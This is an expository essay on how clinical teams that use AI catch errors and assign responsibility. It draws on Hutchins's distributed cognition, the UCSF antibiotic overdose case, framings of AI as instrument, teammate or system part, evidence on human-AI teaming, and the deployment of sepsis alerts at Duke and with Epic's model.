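# Distributed cognition in clinical teams that use AI: who catches mistakes and who answers for them

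## What distributed cognition is and how a team catches its own mistakes

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats thinking as the work of a whole system of people, tools and records, not only of single minds. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed it in the 1980s and 1990s by closely observing ships' navigators and airline pilots. Researchers have since applied it to hospitals, where the care of one patient involves doctors, nurses, pharmacists, charts, screens and pumps. Some of those screens now show the output of artificial intelligence (AI) software that warns of sepsis, marks suspicious areas on mammograms, flags questionable prescriptions or drafts consultation notes. Distributed cognition offers a way to work out where a mistake enters such a system and who could notice it, but who should answer for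 the mistake is a separate question for ethics and law.

### The unit of analysis

Hutchins writes in *Studying Cognition in the Wild* that he trained as a cognitive anthropologist and that his early fieldwork was on how Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reason in public litigation. For his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he did the same kind of fieldwork with the navigation team of a US Navy ship. In a review of the book, Bazerman (1996) highlights its criticism that cognitive science at the time had modelled the formal symbol systems people invented and mistaken them for cognition as it occurs in life.

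Hutchins did not throw out that field's questions, though. Cognitive scientists ask how a mind represents information, how it transforms those representations and how it passes them along. He put the same questions to a larger object, such as a cockpit with two pilots in it. The choice of object is what he calls the unit of analysis, and enlarging it has a practical advantage. What goes on inside a head is a matter of inference, whereas an observer can watch much of what goes on inside a cockpit, because the information sits on dials and cards and in spoken words. The usual name for the dials and cards is artifacts, meaning any made things that hold or transform information in the work. A chart is an artifact, and so is a checklist or a model's risk score. (Whether an AI system is only an artifact or something closer to a colleague is a dispute of its own.)

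Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, including that of one person with a pencil. As a method, it involves following information wherever it goes to understand how work gets done. Hutchins also makes the bolder claim that a system of people and tools can have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of its members. Someone who doubts that a cockpit literally remembers anything can still use the method to trace an error.

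### One number on its way through a cockpit

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows a few numbers through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, as it comes in to land. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight, so to fly slowly the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft is too close to a stall, where the wing no longer gives enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to determine them again for every landing. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists.

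The crew finds the landing speed from the airplane's weight. About 25 to 30 minutes before touchdown, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration, it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet that usually has one printed card for every 2,000 pounds. The card gives 128 knots as the speed for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees, along with the minimum speeds for the other settings. Because each card lists the speeds for its weight, a pilot who picks the right card gets the right speeds without doing any arithmetic.

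Next the pilot posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot who is flying reads them back, which exposes a misheard figure. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the chosen values on the rim of their own airspeed dial. During the final approach, a checklist item has both pilots compare the bugs on the two dials with each other and with the card. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out the difference between the actual and intended speeds, such as "plus four" for four knots too fast. Pilots can judge this difference without arithmetic by using the orange marker that shows the target speed on the dial, although engineers didn't design it for that purpose. The marker's base covers about ten knots of the scale, so a needle pointing at any part of it is within five knots of the target.

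Speed bugs, the markers on a cockpit's airspeed dial, change the pilot's task. Instead of recalling a number, reading a scale and comparing the two, the pilot looks to see whether the needle is near a marker. The pilots' memories are no better with the bugs than without them, so Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs memory aids, as people usually do. He argues that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering.

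The same speed appears in several places at once, so people can catch mistakes by comparing them. The comparisons catch different mistakes. Checking one dial against the other can show that one pilot set a dial wrongly. Checking the weight on the card against the fuel panel, a few inches above it, can show that the pilots are using the wrong card. But if the weight on the panel is itself wrong, the card, the spoken figures and both dials will all agree and all be wrong. A pilot could then notice the mistake only from their own sense of what speed is normal for this aircraft.

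Hutchins built his account from an airline's operations manual and from observing more than 100 flights. No crew failed to set the speeds on any of them. He calls the account "somewhat stylized". It explains well how the arrangement works, but explains less about how it breaks down. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, grants that the approach improved on studies of individual pilots, but argues that it falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

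### What it takes to notice someone else's mistake

Hutchins's work on ships deals with failure more directly. In *Learning from Error*, the psychologist Seifert and Hutchins report on navigation teams they watched and recorded aboard several naval vessels. One person can navigate in open water, but near a port the work takes a team. Bearing observers sight landmarks through a telescopic sight and report each direction as three digits, which a plotter turns into lines on a chart. Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error" in this work, but the teams caught and corrected "virtually all" of the errors themselves. An observer who saw only their final output would not have suspected many. The paper doesn't count the errors or the corrections, so "virtually all" is the judgement of two experienced observers rather than a measured detection rate.

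From these observations they drew four conditions for detecting an error:

- **Access.** The person must be able to see or hear the faulty action, or some indication of it.
- **Expectation.** The person must know the process, or what its result should be, well enough to recognise a discrepancy. (Their own label is "knowledge/expectation".)
- **Attention.** The person must actually monitor the action and hold it against that expectation.
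- **Perspective.** People who see a task differently attend to different aspects of it, and so notice different discrepancies.

Seifert and Hutchins call all four necessary, although they define perspective more loosely than the rest. People sometimes catch their own slips without changing viewpoint, but a team can notice a wider range of mistakes when the checker's perspective differs from that of whoever made the mistake.

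On a ship, the person who takes a bearing may treat it as just three digits read from a scale. The plotter has to treat it as a direction in the world, and so can notice when it makes no sense. The procedure also helps catch errors. Any two lines on the chart will cross somewhere, so two bearings give a position even when one is wrong. Navigators therefore take a third. The three lines form a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is off. The check works because the third bearing is a new sighting and not a copy of the other two.

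In another of their examples, a novice was on a ship due west of its harbour at noon. Someone asked him how much farther west the ship could go and still be back by 16:00. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour, which gave a point far to the west. A more experienced quartermaster objected that a ship that went that far would never be back in time. The right method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position from the four hours available, then halve the remainder. A ship one hour out could therefore go west for another hour and a half. The quartermaster could see the chart, knew the problem and was watching. He was also thinking about the ship's return, while the novice was thinking about the distance it could cover.

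He knew the problem because people on these ships begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move up to jobs that process what the beginners report. The person who receives a number has usually produced such numbers before and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins point out that nobody seems to have planned this and that other workplaces may not have it. Hospitals mostly lack it. Doctors have not worked their way up through the pharmacy, and nobody on a ward has done the job of a machine-learning model.

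Arrangements that help a team detect errors also have drawbacks. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches the others do them. The evaluator adds attention and a separate viewpoint, but the team has one fewer skilled person doing the work, and the evaluator often finds an error later than someone involved in the calculation could have. Working within sight and earshot of one another makes errors easier to catch but distraction more likely. Under a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for the mistakes of others.

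One of these trade-offs is closely relevant to AI. In their 1989 conference paper, Seifert and Hutchins consider giving the bearing observers a display of the full compass to remind them what the digits mean. This would help an observer reject an implausible reading, but they warn that knowing which readings are plausible may also influence what the observer sees. An outside expectation makes some errors easier to catch, but it also brings the viewpoints of the checker and the person being checked closer together. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify this trade-off.

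### The approach in hospitals

*A scoping review of distributed cognition in acute care clinical decision-making* (Wilson, Daniel and colleagues, 2023) covers 37 studies that applied the approach to hospital care, selected from 6,083 search results. Eighteen were set in intensive care and the rest in operating rooms, inpatient wards and emergency departments. Researchers observed people at work in 35 of the studies, and none of the 37 used only quantitative methods.

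Wilson and colleagues group the topics of these studies into seven themes: information flow, task coordination, team communication, situational awareness (understanding what is happening with the patient and what is likely to come next), the design of electronic records, system-level errors, and decisions that several people make together. Information flow and coordination are the most common themes, with about 30 studies each. Researchers studied the patient record more than any other artifact, in electronic form in 18 studies and on paper in 15.

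This literature has important gaps. Only three studies examined what Hutchins calls the horizon of observation, which is what each person can see and hear of the others' work. This is the condition of access, and nobody can catch a mistake without it. Eleven studies looked at exchanges between clinicians and patients, and four looked at patients' own interactions with artifacts. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and its search ended in September 2020, before hospitals had language models to write or check anything. The review makes a good case that clinical decisions depend on records and colleagues, but it does not measure how often one colleague catches another's mistake.

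In a more recent study, *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025) put head-mounted cameras on eleven senior physicians in the adult and children's emergency departments of one US academic centre. They recorded 24.42 hours of the physicians at work, then played short clips back to them and asked what they had been thinking. Several of the answers fit the four conditions, although the researchers did not use that list. Some physicians wrote out every diagnosis they were considering so that colleagues later in the patient's stay would know the initial concerns. These notes give others access and an expectation. Paper results, such as blood gases, sometimes arrived faster than the electronic version. Interruptions, distance from the patient, distrust of other clinicians and pressure to keep patients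 moving hindered diagnosis. That pressure competed with the wish to wait for more information.

These are physicians' accounts of what helps them, and the researchers did not measure whether it reduced errors. That would be worth measuring because errors are common and often potentially harmful. *Using "Own-Point-of-View" Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2026), a methods paper from the same project, cites an estimate of 7 million errors in about 143 million US emergency visits a year, with half of those errors potentially harmful. Although the theory treats the whole team as its unit, only physicians wore the head cameras and gave interviews. Nurses, who carry out most of the orders, appear in the film only when they come into a physician's camera view.

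### An overdose that passed four checks

In a 2013 case at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the four conditions failed one after another. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). It involved a good deal of automation but no AI. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took an antibiotic, one tablet twice a day. One evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets. Hours later he had a seizure, but he survived.

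The error began with a mix-up of units. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital required doctors to order by weight for a child of his size. The calculated dose did not match the 160-milligram tablet closely enough, so the pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by 38.6 to get 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets after rounding.

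The doctor could see the faulty order on her screen, and she knew that the boy needed one tablet. But she had no attention to spare and no viewpoint but her own, and she had just typed the number she meant to type. The software displayed an overdose warning, and she dismissed it. Doctors at the hospital saw so many unimportant warnings that they routinely clicked past them, a habit known as alert fatigue, and a warning about a huge overdose looked much like a warning about a tiny one.

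The order then went back to the pharmacist, who had the training and the duty to question a dose. But he had asked for 160 himself, so when he saw 160 he didn't notice that the unit was wrong. The pharmacy was busy, and he too went past a warning. He was formally a second checker, but his perspective was almost the same as the doctor's, because the number they were both looking for had come from him.

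The dispensing robot had access of a kind, since it handled every tablet, but it could check them only against the order, not against any expectation of a sensible dose for a boy. It packed exactly what the order specified. A pharmacy technician who had to count out 38 tablets and split another might well have stopped to ask.

The nurse at the bedside was the only person left to catch the error. She was the first to see it as a heap of tablets rather than a figure on a screen, so she had the fresh perspective that the pharmacist lacked, and she did find the number strange. But she wasn't sure enough of what to expect to act on her doubt, because she was working that night on a ward that was not her own, with a patient whose rare disease might explain an unusual prescription. When she scanned the barcode, the system confirmed that the dose matched the order, and she took that to mean the dose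 was right.

A barcode scan compares the drug and the patient with the order, so it will catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient. If the order itself is wrong, the scan can only confirm that the drug and the patient match it. The robot's work has the same limit. Neither checks the order against the boy's weight, his usual dose or common sense about tablets, in the way that a navigator's third bearing checks a position against the landmark.

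If a team runs three independent checks, each of which misses one mistake in ten, a mistake gets past all three once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if two of the checks only compare things with the order, they miss every mistake in the order itself, and such a mistake gets through one time in ten, a hundred times as often. The degree to which two checkers, human or machine, fail on the same cases is called error overlap. Counting the checkers does not reveal it, and it matters just as much when one of them is an AI system.

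### Automation bias and the three kinds of responsibility

What happened at the bedside is close to a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation instead of making one's own check. A clinician may act on a wrong prompt, or may overlook a problem because no prompt appeared. This need not involve laziness or ignorance. The nurse had noticed the problem but let a machine's confirmation settle the question. Automation bias affects two of the four conditions. It gradually reduces the checker's attention, because the machine seems to be monitoring already, and it replaces the checker's own expectation with the machine's output.

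Saying that the nurse, the doctor or the hospital was responsible can mean at least three different things. One is task responsibility, the duty, fixed in advance, to do or check something. The pharmacist had to review the dose, and the nurse had to verify the drug and the patient before giving it. A person can follow the procedure for such a task and still let a mistake through, as the nurse did when she scanned the barcode. People can also take on more than their share. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that each navigator seemed to feel responsible for every part of the process he could contribute to, which helps explain how the teams caught so many mistakes.

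Accountability means having to explain an outcome and answer for it to others, such as the patient's family, a hospital inquiry or a professional board. It comes after the event, and it may fall on the last person to care for the patient, even if that person had no fair chance of seeing the error. Someone whose job never included checking, such as the head of a department, may also be held accountable.

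Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be sanctioned for harm. It can be separate from the other two. An employer may have to pay damages for a nurse's mistake even though no manager was on the ward at the time, and a software company whose order screen made the error more likely may have shifted the cost to the hospital by contract years earlier.

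## How an AI tool fits into the system: instrument, team member or part

A hospital that installs an AI tool has to decide who will check its output and who will keep it reliable. The answer depends on whether people see the tool as an instrument like a laboratory test, a member of the team, or one part of a larger system of people and machines. Several writers combine these descriptions, but different people have the job of catching mistakes under each one.

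### AI as an instrument

Doctors act on potassium levels and order magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans every day, though few know the chemistry of the test or the physics of the scan. In *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) explain that doctors can safely use such machines as black boxes because other people have taken responsibility for making them work. Companies build the machines, government bodies certify them, and trained staff calibrate and operate them.

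On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether doctors trust an AI tool as they would a person. Sokol and colleagues want people to judge the tool by its reliability and robustness. They quote a remark that when an ordinary machine becomes unpredictable, "we think that it is broken" rather than call it creative.

The doctor still checks whether the result fits the patient. If a potassium level looks absurd in someone who seems well, the doctor orders a repeat. The manufacturer, the regulator and the technical staff are responsible for the machine's general accuracy. Nobody expects a doctor on a ward round to notice that an analyser has drifted by a few per cent.

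Sokol and colleagues see AI as more than an instrument. They think clinicians welcome it more readily as a digital partner that adds evidence or counters a bias than as a source of recommendations to accept or reject. They also concede that medicine mostly lacks agreed frameworks for developing and deploying these systems. AI therefore has only partial counterparts to the bodies that make an MRI scanner safe to use as a black box.

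### AI as a team member

In an issue brief on diagnosis, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes AI as a team member and rejects the comparison with tools. The brief opens with the example of a 72-year-old woman whose smart watch reported an abnormal heart rhythm three times in a month. She felt well and didn't trust the watch, so she didn't contact her doctor. At her yearly visit, her heart tracing is normal, but she mentions that her sister has atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and asks whether she needs more tests. The agency sees this as an exchange among patient, clinician and AI, with the AI "capable of understanding, interpreting, reasoning, relating, responding" and collaborating.

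Other writers who favour the language of teams credit software with less. Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, state that AI systems do not think, understand or bear responsibility. They chose "colleague" to provoke medical educators, and their more exact term is "consequential participant". They argue that an AI output enters a conversation, where people cite it, defer to it or override it, and that a clinician trained to think of AI as another stethoscope will be unprepared for this. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, place AI systems on a spectrum from simple instruments to dynamic partners, depending on how far the systems adapt and act on their own initiative. For safety-critical decisions, they want AI to be only an adviser with little initiative.

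If the AI is a participant, everyone on the team shares the job of questioning it. Yuh and colleagues want staff to question an algorithm as routinely as they would question a senior doctor's plan, and they borrow the "two-challenge rule" from TeamSTEPPS, an AHRQ training programme for hospital teams. Under this rule, anyone with a safety concern must voice it at least twice, then escalate it if nobody acknowledges it. The team also has to agree who interprets the output, who validates it and who signs, and record its reasons when it departs from the AI's advice.

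The metaphor works less well for upkeep and for handling objections. Doctors and nurses are expected to keep their own training current, whereas software depends on other people to test and correct it. A colleague who hears the same worry twice may go back and look at the patient, but a risk score stays the same however often a nurse objects to it. Her objection only helps if it reaches someone who can overrule the score or have the software repaired. In one of their teaching cases, Yuh and colleagues ask what escalation would look like when nobody in the room built the algorithm, but they leave the question open.

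### AI as part of a joint system

In Hutchins's distributed cognition, an AI tool is one of the artifacts through which information passes. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods started a related approach, cognitive systems engineering, in the early 1980s, when designers tended to treat the person and the machine as separate units that interact through a screen. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying the two together as a "joint cognitive system" and asking how well they keep control of a changing situation. Hutchins mostly follows how information changes form as it moves through a system, whereas Hollnagel and Woods focus more on how the system copes with surprises.

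An analyst using either approach would look for whoever best meets the four conditions for detection, rather than assume that the person nearest the output should check it, and would expect the answer to change with the workload. The duty of upkeep also widens to cover staffing, screen layout and notice of software changes as well as the software itself. This duty falls largely on the deployer, meaning the hospital, practice or health system that puts the tool into use.

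*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Over the study, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

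The fall in disagreement has at least two possible explanations: the radiologists learned when the tool was right, or they slipped into automation bias as their workload grew. Later scans do not show which is correct. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice, radiologist and tool agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis could have been a false alarm, or the clot could have cleared with treatment. Individual radiologists also worked with the tool very differently. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged and others accepted nearly all of them, a difference that an accuracy figure for the software alone would not show.

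### Are people and artifacts too different to describe alike?

The main objection to distributed cognition is that it describes people and things in the same terms. Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist who studies how people use technology, raised this objection in the 1990s when comparing the approach with activity theory, which has roots in Soviet psychology and starts from what a person is trying to do. In her view, an artifact can carry knowledge between people but does not itself know anything, and treating people and artifacts alike as nodes in a network neglects human purposes.

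In the overdose at UCSF, a barcode scanner and a nurse both checked the 38½ tablets, and a diagram of the information flow could show them as two similar boxes. But the scanner compared codes, while the nurse understood that a boy would swallow the tablets and did not want him harmed. She could also be called on to explain her actions afterwards. Writing only that "the system" missed the error leaves out the nurse, the one checker who could have cared about it, and the managers who decided how the ward would run.

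One reply is that describing people and tools in the same terms need not imply that they are the same kind of thing. A hospital's accounts list nurses' wages and electricity in the same currency without implying that the two are alike. Describing the scanner and the nurse in the same terms can even clarify how they differ, by showing that the scanner had no expectation of what a sensible dose would be. Yuh and colleagues defend their metaphor of AI as a colleague in a similar way. They write that professional accountability "remains entirely human" and that the metaphor is worthwhile only if it makes AI easier to question.

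This reply works for distributed cognition as a method of tracing mistakes, but it gives less support to Hutchins's bolder claim that the cockpit itself remembers. The four conditions also explain only who could notice a mistake, and the nurse did notice but gave the tablets anyway. To explain why she did, and what she ought to have done, an analyst has to consider her aims, her authority on an unfamiliar ward and her duties, none of which the theory covers.

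### From a paper chart to a language model

A paper chart is fairly easy to check because it holds what someone wrote on it, it looks the same to everyone who reads it, and any gaps or illegible handwriting are visible. A language model, the kind of AI that generates text, differs from a paper chart in several ways that affect whether a team will notice a mistake.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones. Two doctors who consult it separately may therefore act on different answers, and a colleague who tries to reproduce a strange answer may get a sensible one. Conflicting answers can be a useful warning. But five matching answers from one model are not five independent checks, because whatever caused an error once can cause it again each time.

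Mistakes are also harder to see in fluent text. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) argues that output that sounds like judgement invites people to defer in a way that a fixed reading does not. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students given no explanation, and the students' confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. This damages the condition of expectation, because the text supplies a plausible expectation of its own. In an invented teaching case from Yuh and colleagues, an AI-drafted discharge summary records a normal neurological examination that nobody performed. The error is found only because a physiotherapist, who has to get the patient moving, questions the plan based on it.

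An update can change the tool without any visible sign. This undermines what staff have learned about its weak spots, and can do harm even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. All ten mistakes are in patients who have had lung surgery. The radiologists know the tool is weak on these patients, so they read those scans with special care and catch all ten. A new version gets 95 right, but its five mistakes are in scans that the radiologists now only glance at. The number of mistakes that get past the team may therefore rise from none to five. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, report that in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, updates meant to raise an AI's accuracy could lower the performance of the human-AI team if they disrupted what users had learned about the AI's behaviour.

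Finally, a model has only the information that reaches it. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients whose measurements match at a given moment, although one is recovering and nearly ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need intensive care. A model that works from a single snapshot will make the same prediction for both. A nurse who has looked after them since the morning would not confuse them. A paper chart also lacks her knowledge, but clinicians draw their own conclusions from a chart, whereas the model gives them one.

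The team may also never learn what the AI could have told them. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, warn that people tend to keep their exchanges with AI short and confined to the task, so useful information stays hidden unless someone asks for it. They base this on research into creative work under time pressure, so it only suggests what might happen on a hospital ward.

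### Testing the laboratory analogy

Some of these differences do little to weaken the comparison with a laboratory test. When laboratories change their equipment or chemicals, staff run samples with known values and compare the results before they report anything on a patient. An AI update calls for the same precaution from the deployer. Varying output is also a problem for only some kinds of AI. A program that analyses images will normally give the same result for the same scan unless the software changes.

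Testing against known samples, however, requires a known answer. A laboratory can easily prepare a sample with a known potassium level, but it cannot prepare a reference patient who definitely has sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection that Sokol and colleagues use as their main example. They write that medicine still lacks rigorous clinical criteria and laboratory tests for sepsis. They also note that many of AI's successes in medicine come from self-contained imaging tasks, where a known answer is easier to find. The analogy with a laboratory instrument is therefore strongest for these imaging tools, which are also the tools that least resemble a colleague.

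A language model can change its answer when a doctor mentions what she suspects, which a blood analyser does not do. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models, mainly on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the simulations, clinicians gave the AI their list of possible diagnoses and their proposed next steps. The paper concludes that such input may change the AI's later advice, sometimes for the better and sometimes harmfully. This matters most when the doctor wants a second opinion, because a model that has already been given her diagnosis may return something closer to a copy of it than to an independent opinion.

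The AI tool's fluency is the biggest problem with comparing it to a laboratory instrument. A potassium level of 6.1 is high, but the doctor still has to work out why and what to do about it. Like the AI tool, the laboratory lacks a full picture of the patient, but this misleads no one because a number doesn't look like a judgment about the whole case. A paragraph recommending treatment reads as though its author had weighed the whole case. The doctor would usually check whether a result fits the patient, and this is harder when the text already argues that it does.

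The comparison suits a narrow tool with a fixed version, a measurable target and someone who tests it regularly. For a general language model, it is better read as a standard that the deployer has yet to meet. The doctor at the bedside cannot do that work in the deployer's place, because she sees one patient at a time, and a tool that fails in one case out of fifty may look faultless to her for weeks.

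### What reviews of human-AI teams have found

Experiments can partly answer whether AI makes a good team member. Team cognition is the understanding that members share of their task and of one another, which lets them anticipate each other's actions. Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025. In simulated emergencies, teams with better situation awareness also tended to perform better, and adding an AI teammate changed how the people coordinated. Well-timed AI advice about teamwork, such as how to divide resources, could improve satisfaction and performance.

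Comparisons with all-human teams conflict. In one study in the review, people in teams with AI teammates rated their teammates more highly and coordinated better. But *When robots reshape teams*, a paper on search and rescue, reports that teams with autonomous agents are consistently less efficient than all-human teams at processing information and maintaining situation awareness. This may be partly because the more favourable study examined people who believed their teammates were autonomous agents. That study is therefore better evidence of the effect of this belief than of what a machine contributes.

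People also misjudge what AI can do. In work by Kelly and colleagues that the review describes, participants overestimated their AI teammates and assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem would be good at others. Repeated feedback did not fully correct them. A clinician who made the same assumption might trust a model's drug doses because its summaries were good. However, one study in the review found that people performed better in the long run when their training presented the AI as a teammate rather than a tool. This lends some support to Yuh and colleagues' choice of metaphor, though the study was not done in a hospital.

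Little of this evidence comes from medicine. Healthcare accounts for 9% of the studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, compared with 19% for gaming and entertainment and 22% for general work with no particular industry. None of the four studies they label as dealing with team cognition is in healthcare. One healthcare study of how people and AI settle into working together found that early conflict was common and that some participants never got past it. The reviewers did not grade the quality of individual studies. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a broader survey, lists laboratory settings and unrepresentative samples as limitations of a study in which planning together improved a team's shared understanding.

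*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans. In the most common design, clinicians judged the same kinds of cases with and without AI. This measures what one person does with one tool and reveals little about the team around them. Only 11 studies focused on putting a tool into practice. About 86% reported favourable results, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an estimate of how well clinicians and AI work together, because many studies took place in controlled settings and few tracked patient outcomes.

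The healthcare studies also contain little about who checks the AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians about it, and only six tested whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's reliability. Six of the 140 studies proposed continued monitoring after installation for a decline in a tool's performance, as laboratory staff routinely do. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence that decision.

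## Sepsis alerts: who watches the screen and who acts

Sepsis arises when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics and often a large volume of intravenous fluid. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. But early sepsis is easy to confuse with heart failure, a blood clot in the lungs or alcohol withdrawal. Many US hospitals therefore run software that checks patients' records day and night and raises an alert when the figures start to look like sepsis.

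A sepsis prediction model is a formula that developers fit to the records of past patients. It gives high scores to patients whose records resemble those of people who later developed sepsis. Perhaps the most widely used model comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records. Its current version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs given to produce a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but also causes more false alarms.

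Someone then has to receive the alert, look at the patient, decide whether the alert is right and, if it is, start treatment. Hospitals have divided these jobs in very different ways.

### A nurse with a tablet at Duke

Earlier automatic warnings at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had frustrated staff without improving patients' outcomes, so the team that began work on a new system in 2016 wanted someone other than the busy emergency staff to receive the alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, describes the resulting system, Sepsis Watch, which went live in November 2018.

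At Duke, the alerts go to a rapid response nurse, a critical-care nurse who helps with worsening patients throughout the hospital. The nurse carries a tablet that lists the emergency department's patients, with black cards for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis and red cards for those the model rates as high risk. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every patient in either group. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, reviews the case independently, and the nurse moves the patient to the treatment list only if the physician confirms. The nurse then tracks whether the tests and drugs due within three and six hours have been ordered and completed.

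In this arrangement, the nurse monitors the whole list of patients without having examined any of them, and speaks by telephone with the doctor, who knows the patient but has no time to study a list. Neither can start treatment based on the model alone.

The nurse's attention is also limited, because the rapid response team has other patients all over the hospital. Duke's team therefore set the model's threshold partly by how much they thought one person could handle, at most four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about seven were at high risk. If those groups did not overlap, the nurse would have about ten patients to call about in each 12-hour shift.

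An early version of the application let a nurse "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient from the screen for 12 hours. The designers removed this feature so that every patient stayed visible. They also had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly when an antibiotic was due. Previously, the rapid response nurse had called the charge nurse, who runs the shift, and relied on that nurse to pass the message on, but this extra step did not work well.

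Some of the system's value may have little to do with prediction. Patients with sepsis were due three items within three hours: antibiotics, a blood culture and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Before Sepsis Watch, 1,377 adults developed sepsis in the department over six months, and only 51% of them received all three. Staff often did one item and missed the next. A nurse with a list of unfinished tasks could help staff complete all three even if the model's forecasts were poor.

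### The work that made the alerts usable

The workflow diagram includes the nurse's phone call to the doctor but leaves out how hard that call could be. Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses had little to do with the emergency doctors. Now a nurse from another part of the hospital was calling a senior physician, who normally decides which patients need attention, to say that software had flagged a patient.

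Elish and Watkins studied how the hospital absorbed this change in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, which somebody has to repair before the system can function. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this "repair work". They had to navigate the professional hierarchy and put emotional effort into choosing how and when to tell a doctor about a risk score. They also drew on their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules, according to *Disruption and Repair*, a page from Data & Society, which published the study. Elish and Watkins say such work often goes unseen and undervalued, while building the model gets the credit.

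Duke's clinical leaders added to the nurses' burden by giving low priority to a model that could explain its scores. Their reasons were sensible. Sepsis has many causes, the treatment is largely the same for all of them, and the leaders preferred accuracy. But doctors who received a call wanted to know why the patient needed attention. Dina Sarro, a nurse who helped lead the team, says in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. The nurse had to rely on her own standing and her own reading of the record to give the reasons the software didn't provide.

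The hospital planned for part of this. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the doctors. They presented the software as a home-grown aid and avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding students and trainees. A hospital that buys a finished model avoids the programming, but it still has to decide who calls whom and persuade those people to answer.

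Sendak and colleagues report no patient outcomes, only a plan to compare the periods before and after the launch. Their paper and the ethnography explain how a hospital can get staff to respond to alerts, but they cannot show that the response saved lives.

### Epic's model and the arithmetic of false alarms

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When comparing a random patient who developed sepsis with a random patient who did not, the model gave the septic patient the higher score 63% of the time. A useless model would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported a much higher figure than 63%.

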